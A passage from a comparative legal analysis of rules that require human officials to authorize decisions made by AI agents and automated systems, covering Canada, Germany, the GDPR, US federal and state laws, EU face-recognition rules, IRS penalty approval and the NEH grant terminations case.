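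Canada's immigration department, for example, assessed a tool that finds patterns in large data sets and automates parts of the department's workflow (IRCC, 2023). The tool scored 52 points for risk. The department earned 35 points for reducing risk, which was too few to lower the score, so the tool stayed at 52 points, which put it at level II. The department used an older questionnaire, so the points are not strictly comparable with today's, but 52 out of 169 is 31 percent, which would also be level II. At that level, the department had to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary of it. The directive did not require an officer to make the final decision, though officers do so on every application.

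Other systems are assessed at lower impact levels than a layperson might expect. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts employment insurance work gives a score of 30, which is level I and requires no expert review or notice to claimants. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) designed an AI assistant to clear a backlog of pay cases, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* puts the assistant at level II. Some employees in that backlog may be waiting for money, but the directive does not require a person to make the final decision at level II.

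The scoring method is part of the explanation. A department that gave the worst possible answer to every question about the decision and its impact on people would score 60 points, or 36 percent, which is still level II. The system would reach level III only if its data, algorithm or other features added about 26 more points. A simple program that uses tidy data could therefore cut off people's income without a human being required to make the decision, while a complicated program with the same effect would require one.

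The discount also works against claimants. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent and needs a human to make the final decision. If the department has earned 60 points for safeguards such as audit trails, a privacy assessment and an appeals process, the score drops to about 81 points, or 48 percent, and the system no longer needs one. The same is true of any system with between about 86 and 100 risk points that gets the discount. These safeguards may be worth having, but none of them has an official make the final decision.

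Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and Button points out that nobody independent verifies the resulting level. Under the instructions, a department should choose the lowest-scoring option for any question it can't answer, so a department that knows little about its system gets a lower score than one that has investigated and found problems.

Some systems are exempt from the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope excludes national security systems, and it excludes the Canada Revenue Agency because of the statute that created the agency. It also excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Excluding the tax agency leaves a large gap, since it decides how much people owe the state.

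### Germany's bar on automating discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. This test does not depend on how much is at stake. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to close a restaurant that broke the hygiene rules or only restrict its opening hours. It has a margin of judgment when the courts largely leave it to decide whether the facts meet a condition, such as whether an exam essay deserves a pass.

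In line with the argument from discretion, the rule requires an official when a decision involves discretion or a margin of judgment, but that is a poor guide to how much harm the decision can do. German trade law requires an authority to ban a trader who is "unreliable". The authority has no discretion, because it must ban any trader who meets that description, and no margin of judgment, because the courts decide for themselves what the vague word means. If another statute permitted it, software could therefore take away someone's livelihood without an official, whereas a discretionary waiver of a €20 late fee would need one.

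Taxes and benefits, where most mass decisions occur, have looser rules. German tax offices may issue fully automatic assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can supply such a reason by writing in a special free-text field on the return. The separate code for social benefits, including housing benefit, has a similar rule that doesn't mention discretion. The code requires the agency to consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automatic procedure would miss.

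The woman whose employer recorded three months of back pay in one month would have some protection in Germany if she had already written to explain. Letting claimants trigger human attention is sensible because they usually know about unusual circumstances first. But it doesn't help people who don't know the agency is looking at them or who can't write a clear letter.

A legislature can also get around section 35a by changing "may" to "must" in the underlying statute, which removes the discretion and therefore the reason for having an official. The claimant then loses both the official and the possibility of lenient treatment, which is arguably worse than letting software exercise the discretion.

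### Legal or similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a direct test of a decision's effect on a person. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's housing benefit easily qualifies, since the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, used the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect in guidelines it revised in 2018.

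The right in Article 22 has three exceptions. An organization may automate the decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Unlike a bank, a government can create the third exception for itself, because it writes national law. According to the EU's Court of Justice, the safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to comment and to contest the decision. A legislature can meet that requirement with a right to human review after a payment has stopped, so Article 22 in effect requires per-case authorization only until a legislature decides otherwise.

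The Court made that remark about safeguards in a case about credit scores, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it told her little about how it had calculated the score and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would owe people nothing because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

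The ruling concerned one company's score and another company's decision. Applying it within a single benefits agency extends it, though the reasoning seems to apply there too. If officials approve whatever the AI agent proposes, the proposal may already be the decision, in which case the agency needs a law that authorizes it.

It is hard to determine how heavily officials have to rely on the agent to trigger the requirement. At the invented agency, 95 percent of the agent's proposals are correct, so perfectly careful officials would approve 95 percent of them, while officials who never opened a file would approve them all. A court that knew only that officials had approved 97 percent could not easily tell whether they had reviewed the proposals carefully or approved them out of habit.

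In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. It would also specify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. It matters more to lenders and insurers than to public bodies, because it would keep the exception for decisions that the law authorizes, and benefits agencies rarely act under a contract with the claimant.

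The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened its version. Under a 2025 reform, organizations may automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and offer a way to object and reach a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new provisions define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This makes it harder for an agency to count a click as human involvement, but a significant decision can still take effect before anyone has reviewed it.

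### American lists and definitions

The US federal government sorts AI by use, much as the EU AI Act does with its list of high-risk systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers the "high-impact" uses that agencies report in their inventories. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees must explain why.

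An agency that classifies a system as high-impact must assess the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, train its staff, and let people appeal, though its chief AI officer can waive any of these duties. The memorandum also calls for human oversight that suits the use, a much weaker requirement than having an official approve each decision. An agency could classify its benefits agent as high-impact, meet every requirement, and still let the agent stop payments without an official's approval.

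Two state laws go further. Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 5 May 2025 according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), applies whenever an AI system used by a state or local body produces a recommendation or decision that "could impact the rights, duties, or privileges and immunities of a person". A human "in an appropriate responsible position" must then review it and be able to reject or change it. The reviewer must be a state officer or public employee with reasonable training in what AI systems can and can't do. Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025) states this duty in the same words.

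Montana's test is the broadest of those considered here. It covers any decision or recommendation that could affect a person's rights in any way, whether the outcome is good or bad. At the invented agency, an official might have to review all 1,000,000 claims, including the 800,000 where the agent proposes to leave the payment unchanged.

The Montana law does not specify when the review must happen. An agency could argue that it complies if an official reviews the case a month after the payment stopped, since the official can still reverse the decision. The more natural reading may be that review must come before the decision takes effect, at least for a recommendation, which has no effect until someone acts on it. For a decision that the system carries out itself, the wording allows either reading.

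New Hampshire specifies when review must happen but requires it for a much narrower set of decisions. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by State Agencies* (New Hampshire General Court, 2024), in force since July 2024, requires human review only when the agency cannot reverse the result of a recommendation or decision once it has carried it out. In those cases, a human who knows the system's limitations must review it "before the recommendation or decision takes effect". This is close to per-case authorization, although the statute doesn't expressly require the reviewer's consent.

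Whether stopping a benefit is reversible depends on whether its consequences count. The agency can restore the payment with arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The statute also lists areas that irreversible decisions "pertain to", among them limits on a person's rights and freedoms, law enforcement, and the interpretation of state law, including sentencing. A claimant's lawyer would say that any decision in these areas needs prior review. The agency would answer that the list only gives examples of where irreversible decisions occur, and this reading fits the grammar slightly better. Neither state's law sets a penalty for skipping the review.

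The two laws also define AI differently. Montana's definition covers only systems based on machine learning, so a state agency could automate the same decisions with hand-written rules without having to provide a review. New Hampshire's refers to "human-like capabilities" such as reasoning and planning, which describes an AI agent well, but it is unclear whether the definition covers simpler software.

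### Splitting a case into steps

An AI agent rarely needs to make one large decision, because a series of small ones can have the same effect. It can ask a housing benefit claimant for her payslips, record after two weeks that she has not replied, put her payment on hold, and close the claim for inactivity a month later. Each step looks like routine administration. If the law requires an official to authorize only the "final decision", the official may not see the case until the claimant has been without money for a month.

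A rule that covers only formal decisions can miss serious ones even when an agency acts in good faith. In German unemployment insurance, the employment agency may provisionally stop a payment without issuing a formal decision if it learns of facts that end the entitlement. If it does not formally withdraw the original award within two months, it must pay the missing money. Germany's rules on automation govern formal administrative decisions, so they seem not to cover a provisional stop. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does, because two months without income affects someone significantly, whatever the agency calls the stop.

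Canada has dealt with the problem more explicitly. The Government of Canada's guide says that the directive covers a system that makes one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one. It even treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. But the directive doesn't require an official's involvement in every decision it covers. Below level III, a department must complete the questionnaire and meet general duties, such as testing and monitoring the system and telling people how to challenge the result. Even at level III, the requirement applies to the final decision, so a department that held payments automatically and had an official sign the closing letter could claim to comply.

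A drafter could close most of this gap by naming the effects that need approval instead of using the word "decision". A rule that no system may stop, reduce or delay a payment without an official's approval would cover the hold as well as the closing letter. It would also cover harmless delays, such as a payment that waits a day for a bank transfer to clear, so it would need to set a minimum length for the delays it covers.

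### Calling the output advice

An agency can also try to avoid the requirement by keeping an official at the end of the process and describing everything before that as advice. Whether this works depends on the wording of the law. Section 35a restricts only fully automatic decisions, so it does not apply if an official issues the decision, however little thought they gave it. Montana's and New Hampshire's laws expressly cover recommendations. Canada's guide also covers scores, summaries and information that a system gathers from several sources and presents to an officer.

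It is wise to apply the requirement to summaries, especially those that AI agents write, because an agent influences the result by choosing which facts to mention. An official who reads that a claimant "failed to declare income" forms a different first impression than one who reads that her payroll record shows an unusual month, even though neither summary recommends anything.

European regulators have been skeptical of the label "advice". The Article 29 Working Party warned in 2018 that an organization cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The EU institutions' privacy watchdog, the EDPS (2025), says it is wrong to assume that a system makes no automated decisions if a human supervises it. These views don't bind courts, but after the SCHUFA ruling an agency would take a risk by relying on the label alone.

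### Homeland Security's classification of its tools

The clearest current dispute over using human review to avoid the rules concerns the US Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement. Several of its tools fall into categories that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. The department declared that they were not high-impact, saying it did not fully rely on their output when making decisions or taking action. Emily Froude, writing in a personal capacity, accuses the department of using the words "principal basis" as a loophole. She is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group that opposes much of the Trump administration's policy.

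One of these tools is a surveillance tower made by the defense company Anduril. Its software analyzes camera images from along the border, determines whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. In its inventory, quoted by Froude, the department argues that the AI only signals when something it was trained to detect is there. On this view, the tower resembles a motion sensor. Officers investigate the alert and decide for themselves whether to stop or arrest anyone.

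Froude replies that officers can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The software selects what to flag, and nobody reviews the rest. An arrest that follows an alert has obvious legal effects, and she thinks even an encounter with armed officers is significant for a migrant.

The department has a reasonable case about the tower. An alert that someone is standing in the desert doesn't show whether that person has broken the law, so the officer who makes the arrest needs other grounds. Part of Froude's argument is also too broad. She says an output influences whoever has seen it, even if they believe they are judging independently. If that were enough, almost every AI output an official read would be a principal basis for what the official did next, and the word "principal" would have no function.

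Froude's reading of the definition is stronger on reliance. The memorandum's wording is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one, and an output can qualify even if the department does not rely on it fully. The department's stated reason addresses a stricter test than the memorandum's. The objection matters more for software that picks out individuals. Froude also criticizes the treatment of ELITE, an app that immigration officers use to map potential deportation targets in an area. If officers visit an address because the app put it on the map, the app has had a large part in determining whom the state acts against, even though a human carries out the visit.

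Under Canada's guide, the directive would cover a comparable tool, since it applies to biometric technology that selects people for additional scrutiny, even when an officer makes the final decision. But under the American memorandum, a department can cite human review as a reason to avoid the impact assessment and the training requirements, which are the measures most likely to reveal whether its officers really check the software's output.

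## Who gives the authorization and how much it covers

Laws that require human authorization differ in who must give it and how much one authorization covers. Under the strictest, an agency must get a judge's authorization, while under the loosest it only has to print an official's name on the decision letter. How much an authorization covers can matter more than who gives it, because even a judge does little to protect people whose cases the judge never sees.

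### A judge or independent body

The strictest rule applies to live face recognition, in which software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a database. The EU AI Act bans police from using it in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary between countries because each one chooses the purposes, the crimes and the authority that decides.

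Article 5(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, requires police to get authorization for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. Police must submit a reasoned request. The judge or authority may grant it only if evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited to the time, place and people strictly required.

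The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain what counts as a use that needs authorization. Police may install suitable cameras at a railway station without asking a judge. If they later have concrete indications that a terrorist is arriving by train, they need authorization before they start identifying faces. Under the guidelines, prosecutors and investigating judges who supervise the police work cannot give this authorization, because they are not neutral.

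In urgent cases police may start without authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours. *Recital 35*, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, limits this to cases where getting authorization beforehand was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data, the results and the outputs. The guidelines extend the deletion requirement to any database of faces that the police built for that search, but not to one they lawfully keep for other purposes. If the police contest the refusal, a trustee can hold the data in the meantime.

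Article 5(3) doesn't settle what happens to someone police arrested during those 24 hours. Deleting the match might destroy the record a defense lawyer needs to show how the arrest came about.

The judge authorizes a search, not an arrest. A separate sentence in Article 5(3) forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output, so an officer has to check, for example, whether the person was somewhere else at the time of the crime. A benefits law modeled on Article 5(3) would therefore need two provisions, one on who may look through people's records and one on who may stop their payments.

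The Act's rule for searches of recorded footage, Article 26(10), is more lenient. The table compares the two rules, and its entries for recorded footage are based on the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| | Live face recognition | Recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
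| When police must ask | Beforehand, or within 24 hours of starting if the case is urgent | Beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
| Searches that need no authorization | None | The initial identification of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offense |
| After a refusal | Stop and delete all data, results and outputs | Stop and delete the personal data linked to the use |
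| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Police searching recorded footage can request authorization late without showing that the case was urgent. The exemption is also wide enough that a detective with a shop camera's picture of an unknown robber can apparently run it through the software without authorization, even though such a search can bring a complete stranger into an investigation.

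The dates differ because of an amendment. The rule on recorded footage belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, most of which was due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for a group of uses that includes face recognition. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A police force that buys its software in 2026 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore search recorded footage without authorization until 2030, unless national law requires authorization.

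### Two people

After the software reports a match, Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars anyone from acting on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They don't need a judge's permission or a written request. If either of them doesn't confirm the match, the article doesn't require the agency to delete anything.

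The word "separately" matters because the second check is likely to help less if that checker can see that the first has already said yes. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25. But their mistakes are probably related even if they work separately, because two strangers who look alike will tend to fool both checkers.

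Article 14(5) does not require two checkers in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception covers most of the government bodies that would want such a system, and a parliament can use it to exempt its own police with one clause. Article 14(5) and the rule on recorded footage do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the only one of these safeguards against false matches that applies is the ban on relying solely on the output of live face recognition, which can be satisfied by one officer checking the match carefully.

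### A supervisor

American tax law has long required a second person to approve penalties. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress passed in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first decided on it has "personally approved (in writing)" that decision. A higher official whom the Treasury designates may approve it instead. The Senate committee behind the provision worried that examiners were using the threat of penalties as a bargaining chip. If the IRS does not get this approval, a court can cancel a penalty that the taxpayer otherwise deserved.

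Congress didn't specify when the supervisor has to approve, and the courts have disagreed about it for years:

- In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), the federal appeals court in New York required approval by the time the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, the formal letter that lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court. The judges reasoned that approval means little once the supervisor can no longer withhold it.
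- In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the Tax Court set an earlier deadline, the first formal communication to the taxpayer that the IRS has decided to seek penalties.
- In *Laidlaw's Harley Davidson Sales v. Commissioner* (2022), the appeals court for the western states accepted approval at any time before the assessment, provided the supervisor still had the discretion to refuse.
- In *Kroner v. Commissioner* (2022), the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama required only that approval come before the assessment.

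A Treasury regulation of December 2024 largely follows *Chai*. For most penalties that a taxpayer can contest in the Tax Court before paying, the supervisor may approve at any time before the IRS sends the notice of deficiency. This is convenient for the IRS, but it does little to stop an examiner from using the prospect of a penalty to get a settlement without ever asking the supervisor.

A law on AI agents could avoid such litigation by naming the effect that must wait for human authorization, such as a stopped payment. The same approach could keep agencies from splitting a case into steps.

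The Tax Court has also declined to examine how carefully a supervisor reviewed a case. In *Raifman v. Commissioner* (2018), it held that the statute requires only written approval. This keeps trials short, and it resembles the Supreme Court's refusal to let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about his thinking. But it means that a supervisor can satisfy section 6751(b) by signing a form without reading the file.

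U.S. tax law does not require a supervisor to approve the ordinary penalties for filing or paying late, or any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), a couple had claimed a deduction with no basis in law. An IRS program processed their return, calculated the penalty and produced the notices without an examiner. The Tax Court held that the penalty was exempt, though the IRS would have needed a supervisor's approval if an examiner had made the same calculation.

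This made some sense in 1998, because a program that calculates a penalty as 20 percent of an underpayment has no quota to meet and can't use the penalty to bargain. Under the 2024 regulation, a penalty counts as automatic if an IRS program generates the notice proposing it without human involvement, but the exemption from supervisor approval ends if the taxpayer challenges the proposal and an employee considers the response. As with the free-text field on German tax returns, a taxpayer can get a person to look at the case by writing in.

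The exemption fits AI agents poorly. An agent that reads a taxpayer's emails and concludes that the taxpayer was negligent has judged a person's conduct, which is hard to describe as having "calculated" a penalty. But no human took part, which is what mattered in *Walquist*. If courts emphasize the lack of human involvement, the IRS could avoid supervisory approval by taking the examiner out of the process. A court could prevent this by limiting "calculated" to arithmetic, which is probably the better reading. Congress could settle the question by exempting only penalties that follow from undisputed figures.

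### A public employee

Some laws specify who must employ the decision-maker. In the SNAP food-aid program, federal law requires states to use merit-system staff to certify households as eligible. These are public employees hired and promoted on ability and protected from political pressure. They interview the household and make the decision. A state that breaks the staffing rule risks losing federal money for running the program.

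The rule mainly keeps private contractors from deciding who gets food aid. It also limits software, because a program cannot be hired through the civil service. In January 2024, the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, issued guidance on bots and AI. The guidance left the staffing requirement in place, since guidance cannot change a requirement set by statute. States can use software to enter data, compare records or prepare a case, but a merit-system employee remains responsible for the eligibility decision.

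The statute is less clear about what that employee has to do. It governs how the state hires its staff and sets no minimum standard for how they examine a case. If an agent prepares a refusal and a public employee presses a button, the employee has formally made the decision. A civil servant who spent five seconds on the file might therefore comply with the rule, while a contractor's employee who spent an hour on it would break it.

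The Medicaid health insurance program has a similar rule, but it is less restrictive in practice. A state's Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with merit-system staff. But federal rules require states to renew coverage from data they already hold whenever they can, without asking the person for anything. States may let software do this. If the data don't show that the person still qualifies, the state has to send a form before it can end the coverage.

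Software can therefore approve a renewal by itself, but it has to give the person a chance to respond before it can lead to a denial. This resembles the distinction between favorable and adverse decisions that recurs in the arguments for per-case authorization. The protection is incomplete because the person may never receive the form, and the renewal rule does not expressly require an employee to look at the case before coverage ends for lack of a reply.

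### A signature

Article L212-1 of France's code on relations between the public and the administration requires every administrative decision to carry its author's signature, along with the author's first name, surname and position in legible characters. The author must be the official who holds the power to decide, or someone to whom that official has delegated the right to sign. A person who receives an unsigned decision can ask a court to annul it, but the agency can often reissue it with a proper signature.

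Article L212-2 lifts the signature requirement for decisions that an agency delivers through a secure online public service. It also exempts certain tax documents in any form, including payment demands and notices ordering a bank to hand over a debtor's money. All of these must still state the author's name, position and department. In Germany, an authority may omit the name as well as the signature from a written decision that it produces automatically.

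Under the French rule, a claimant whose benefit is stopped knows which official to write to, and a court can check whether that official had the power to decide. But the name doesn't show that the official read the file, because a department can print the same director's name on 50,000 letters in one night and every letter will meet the requirement. The name is therefore evidence of authorization only if another record links the official to the individual case. Whether such a record exists depends on the agency's software.

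### When one authorization covers many people

An authorization can cover a person, a use, a period or a list. At the benefits agency, an official could give any of these:

- Permission for a person lets the agency stop one named claimant's housing benefit.
- Permission for a use lets the AI agent compare payroll records once, in one city, for March.
- Permission for a period lets the agent spend the next 12 months stopping the benefit of anyone whose records differ by more than $500.
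- Permission for a list lets the agency stop 400 payments to claimants whose names are in front of the official.

Officials who permit a particular use of an agent, or permit it to act for a set period, don't know whose money is at stake, much like the minister who signed a general warrant. Permission for a period is little more than a deployment approval with an expiry date. Batch approval, in which one act of permission covers a list of cases, at least identifies everyone it affects.

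A Czech law, Sbírka zákonů's *Zákon č. 230/2025 Sb* (2025), lets a presiding judge at a high court permit a live face recognition system at an international airport for up to 12 months, and renew the permit repeatedly. The application must define the area, the period and the categories of people whom the police may put in the database. The judge has 30 days to decide. Only the applicant takes part in the proceedings, and nobody can appeal. Police had used live face recognition at Prague's international airport for years, but suspended it in August 2025 because they now needed a court's approval, according to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*.

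The permit covers categories of people for a period, and the police decide which individuals fit them. They must tell a designated data officer within 24 hours of adding someone, and must remove the person if the officer objects. They need a separate permit naming the person only when they want to search for someone outside the categories. The judge must grant or refuse that permit within 72 hours. If the matter can't wait, the police may start the search at once and apply within 24 hours.

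The High Court in Prague granted a permit after an application in December 2025. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls this the first practical application of Article 5. The court was reassured that the cameras cover only busy points of the airport and that people evaluate every match. It also regarded the time limit as the key safeguard against routine use. epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026) reports that the length of the permit is secret, so the public can't check that limit. EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* reports that the system has since been running again.

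Before the law passed, Trojánek (2024) argued in *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* that the AI Act requires a court to authorize the search for each specific person, and that approving categories instead would let police add virtually anyone. The second objection is too strong for the law as enacted, because its categories mostly cover people the police could already lawfully detain and missing people whose life or health is in danger. The first is harder to answer, because the judge approves a description and the police decide who matches it.

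The Commission's guidelines partly support each side. They forbid police to scan a festival crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant, but allow a search for one wanted man if there is reason to think he will be there. A year of scanning airport passengers looks more like the forbidden example. However, the guidelines also accept that a request may define categories of people, and that police who expect an attack may search for any member of a terrorist group. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a 12-month permit is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that police need authorization for each concrete use rather than for installing the system.

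A list avoids this problem if nobody can add names after the official has signed, but the official may not have considered the people on it. In December 2022 the *i* newspaper reported that magistrates in northern England had approved 496 warrants in under four minutes, about half a second each. The warrants let energy companies enter homes to fit prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the credit runs out. By law, a magistrate had to be satisfied that entry was reasonably required, which depended on the household. Some of these homes might have had a sick child or a disputed bill. In February 2023 a senior judge, Lord Justice Edis, told magistrates' courts to stop approving such warrants.

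Batch approval is easier to defend if the same fact decides every case. In 1981 Congress reduced a deduction in the food-stamp program (now SNAP) from 20 to 18 percent of earned income. Massachusetts announced the change to more than 16,000 recipients in a standard notice that didn't give each household's new amount. The Supreme Court upheld the notice in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). Congress had changed the rule for everyone with earnings, so officials only had to redo the arithmetic for each household.

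One signature can also cover a list if it only records decisions that officials have made elsewhere. An IRS officer formally assesses taxes by signing a summary record, and supporting records identify each taxpayer and amount. The officer doesn't reconsider anyone's return. A supervisor should already have approved any non-exempt penalty under section 6751(b), so the bulk signature does not replace that individual approval.

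By this standard, the benefits agency could lower 3,000 payments with one signature after a change in the legal rate. It could not properly do the same for 400 people whose payroll records don't match their declared earnings, because each mismatch may have a different explanation. If 5 percent of the agent's proposals are wrong, about 20 of those 400 claimants should keep their money, and the list doesn't show which ones.

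Few statutes address batch approval directly, so whether one approval can cover several people often depends on the statute's grammar. Section 6751(b) refers to the determination behind a particular assessment, and Article 14(5) of the AI Act to "that identification", which suggests a separate decision for each assessment or identification. A clearer law would allow one signature for several people only if the same verified fact justifies the action against all of them. It would also let the official remove one name without holding up the rest. An official who can only accept or reject all 400 stops will be reluctant to reject them over one doubtful case.

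## How officials review a case and how often they catch errors

Even when batch approval is forbidden, officials can open 400 files one after another and approve each within seconds. Whether their review is worth its cost depends partly on the share of errors they catch. The earlier cost example used catch rates of 50 and 10 percent. Studies of people who check automated recommendations mostly suggest a rate between those two, but it varies widely with what the reviewer sees and knows.

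### What counts as meaningful review

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and power to reach a different result. European regulators developed this standard mainly to determine when a decision is solely automated. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party wrote that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system, the organization must be able to show that they really assessed its output. Otherwise, the decisions may count as solely automated.

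Draft guidance issued by the Dutch data protection authority in March 2025 asks organizations to examine their reviewers, the technology and its design, the work process, and the governance around all of these. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the outcome even when the rules let an employee intervene. An agency therefore can't meet the standard just by adding a reject button.

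For the housing benefit claimant, meaningful review would require roughly the following:

- The official can open the payroll record and her letters, and not just the agent's note about them.
- The official knows that back pay can make one month's earnings look too high.
- There is time to call the employer.
- The official can leave the payment running without having to persuade a manager.

Regulators rarely say how much time is enough to review a case, and a fixed minimum would be crude. An official may need two minutes to notice that a payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name, but a day to sort out a disputed dismissal.

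Courts have started to ask for evidence of such conditions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained how qualified they were.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including those that decide eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that such frameworks list what reviewers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

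### Reasons and the humanities grants

Requiring officials to give reasons can show whether they considered a case. In American law, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its action, and a court judges the action by the reasons the agency had at the time, not by reasons its lawyers supply later. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which a federal court in New York decided on 7 May 2026, shows what this duty can reveal.

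In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship in fields such as history and philosophy. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated the agency's grants for links to DEI. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then took over. One, Justin Fox, went through the grants that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He pasted each short project description into ChatGPT and, without defining DEI, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", requesting a yes or no with a brief explanation.

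ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibit because the exhibit promised an inclusive experience. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for one for veterans in West Texas. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets used to make the final list. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, opened the grant applications.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare the projects whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then typed McDonald's signature on the termination letters and sent them.

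The judge, McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, held that the terminations were unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, because the government had targeted viewpoints it associated with DEI, and grants it associated with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the government had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
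- DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants, since Congress had given power over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson.

The plaintiffs had also argued that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on agency decisions. McMahon did not decide that claim, because winning it would have brought them no further relief and recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that the court could hear it. The case is therefore not a precedent for requiring a person to read each file before an agency acts on it.

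The weak human review still mattered to the court's reasoning. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decisions. The judge rejected this because DOGE had overruled him and he could not explain why some grants had survived. The judge called his signature "simply a fig leaf". The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. But it could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation, and the court treated the classifications as the government's own. The lack of individual review also helped the grantees sue as a class, since their grants had all gone through the same process.

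The terminations would have been unlawful even if Fox had studied every application and agreed with ChatGPT each time, because he would still have selected grants by viewpoint and race, and DOGE would still have lacked authority. If McDonald had examined each grant and made up his own mind, the problem of authority might have disappeared, but the constitutional violations would have remained.

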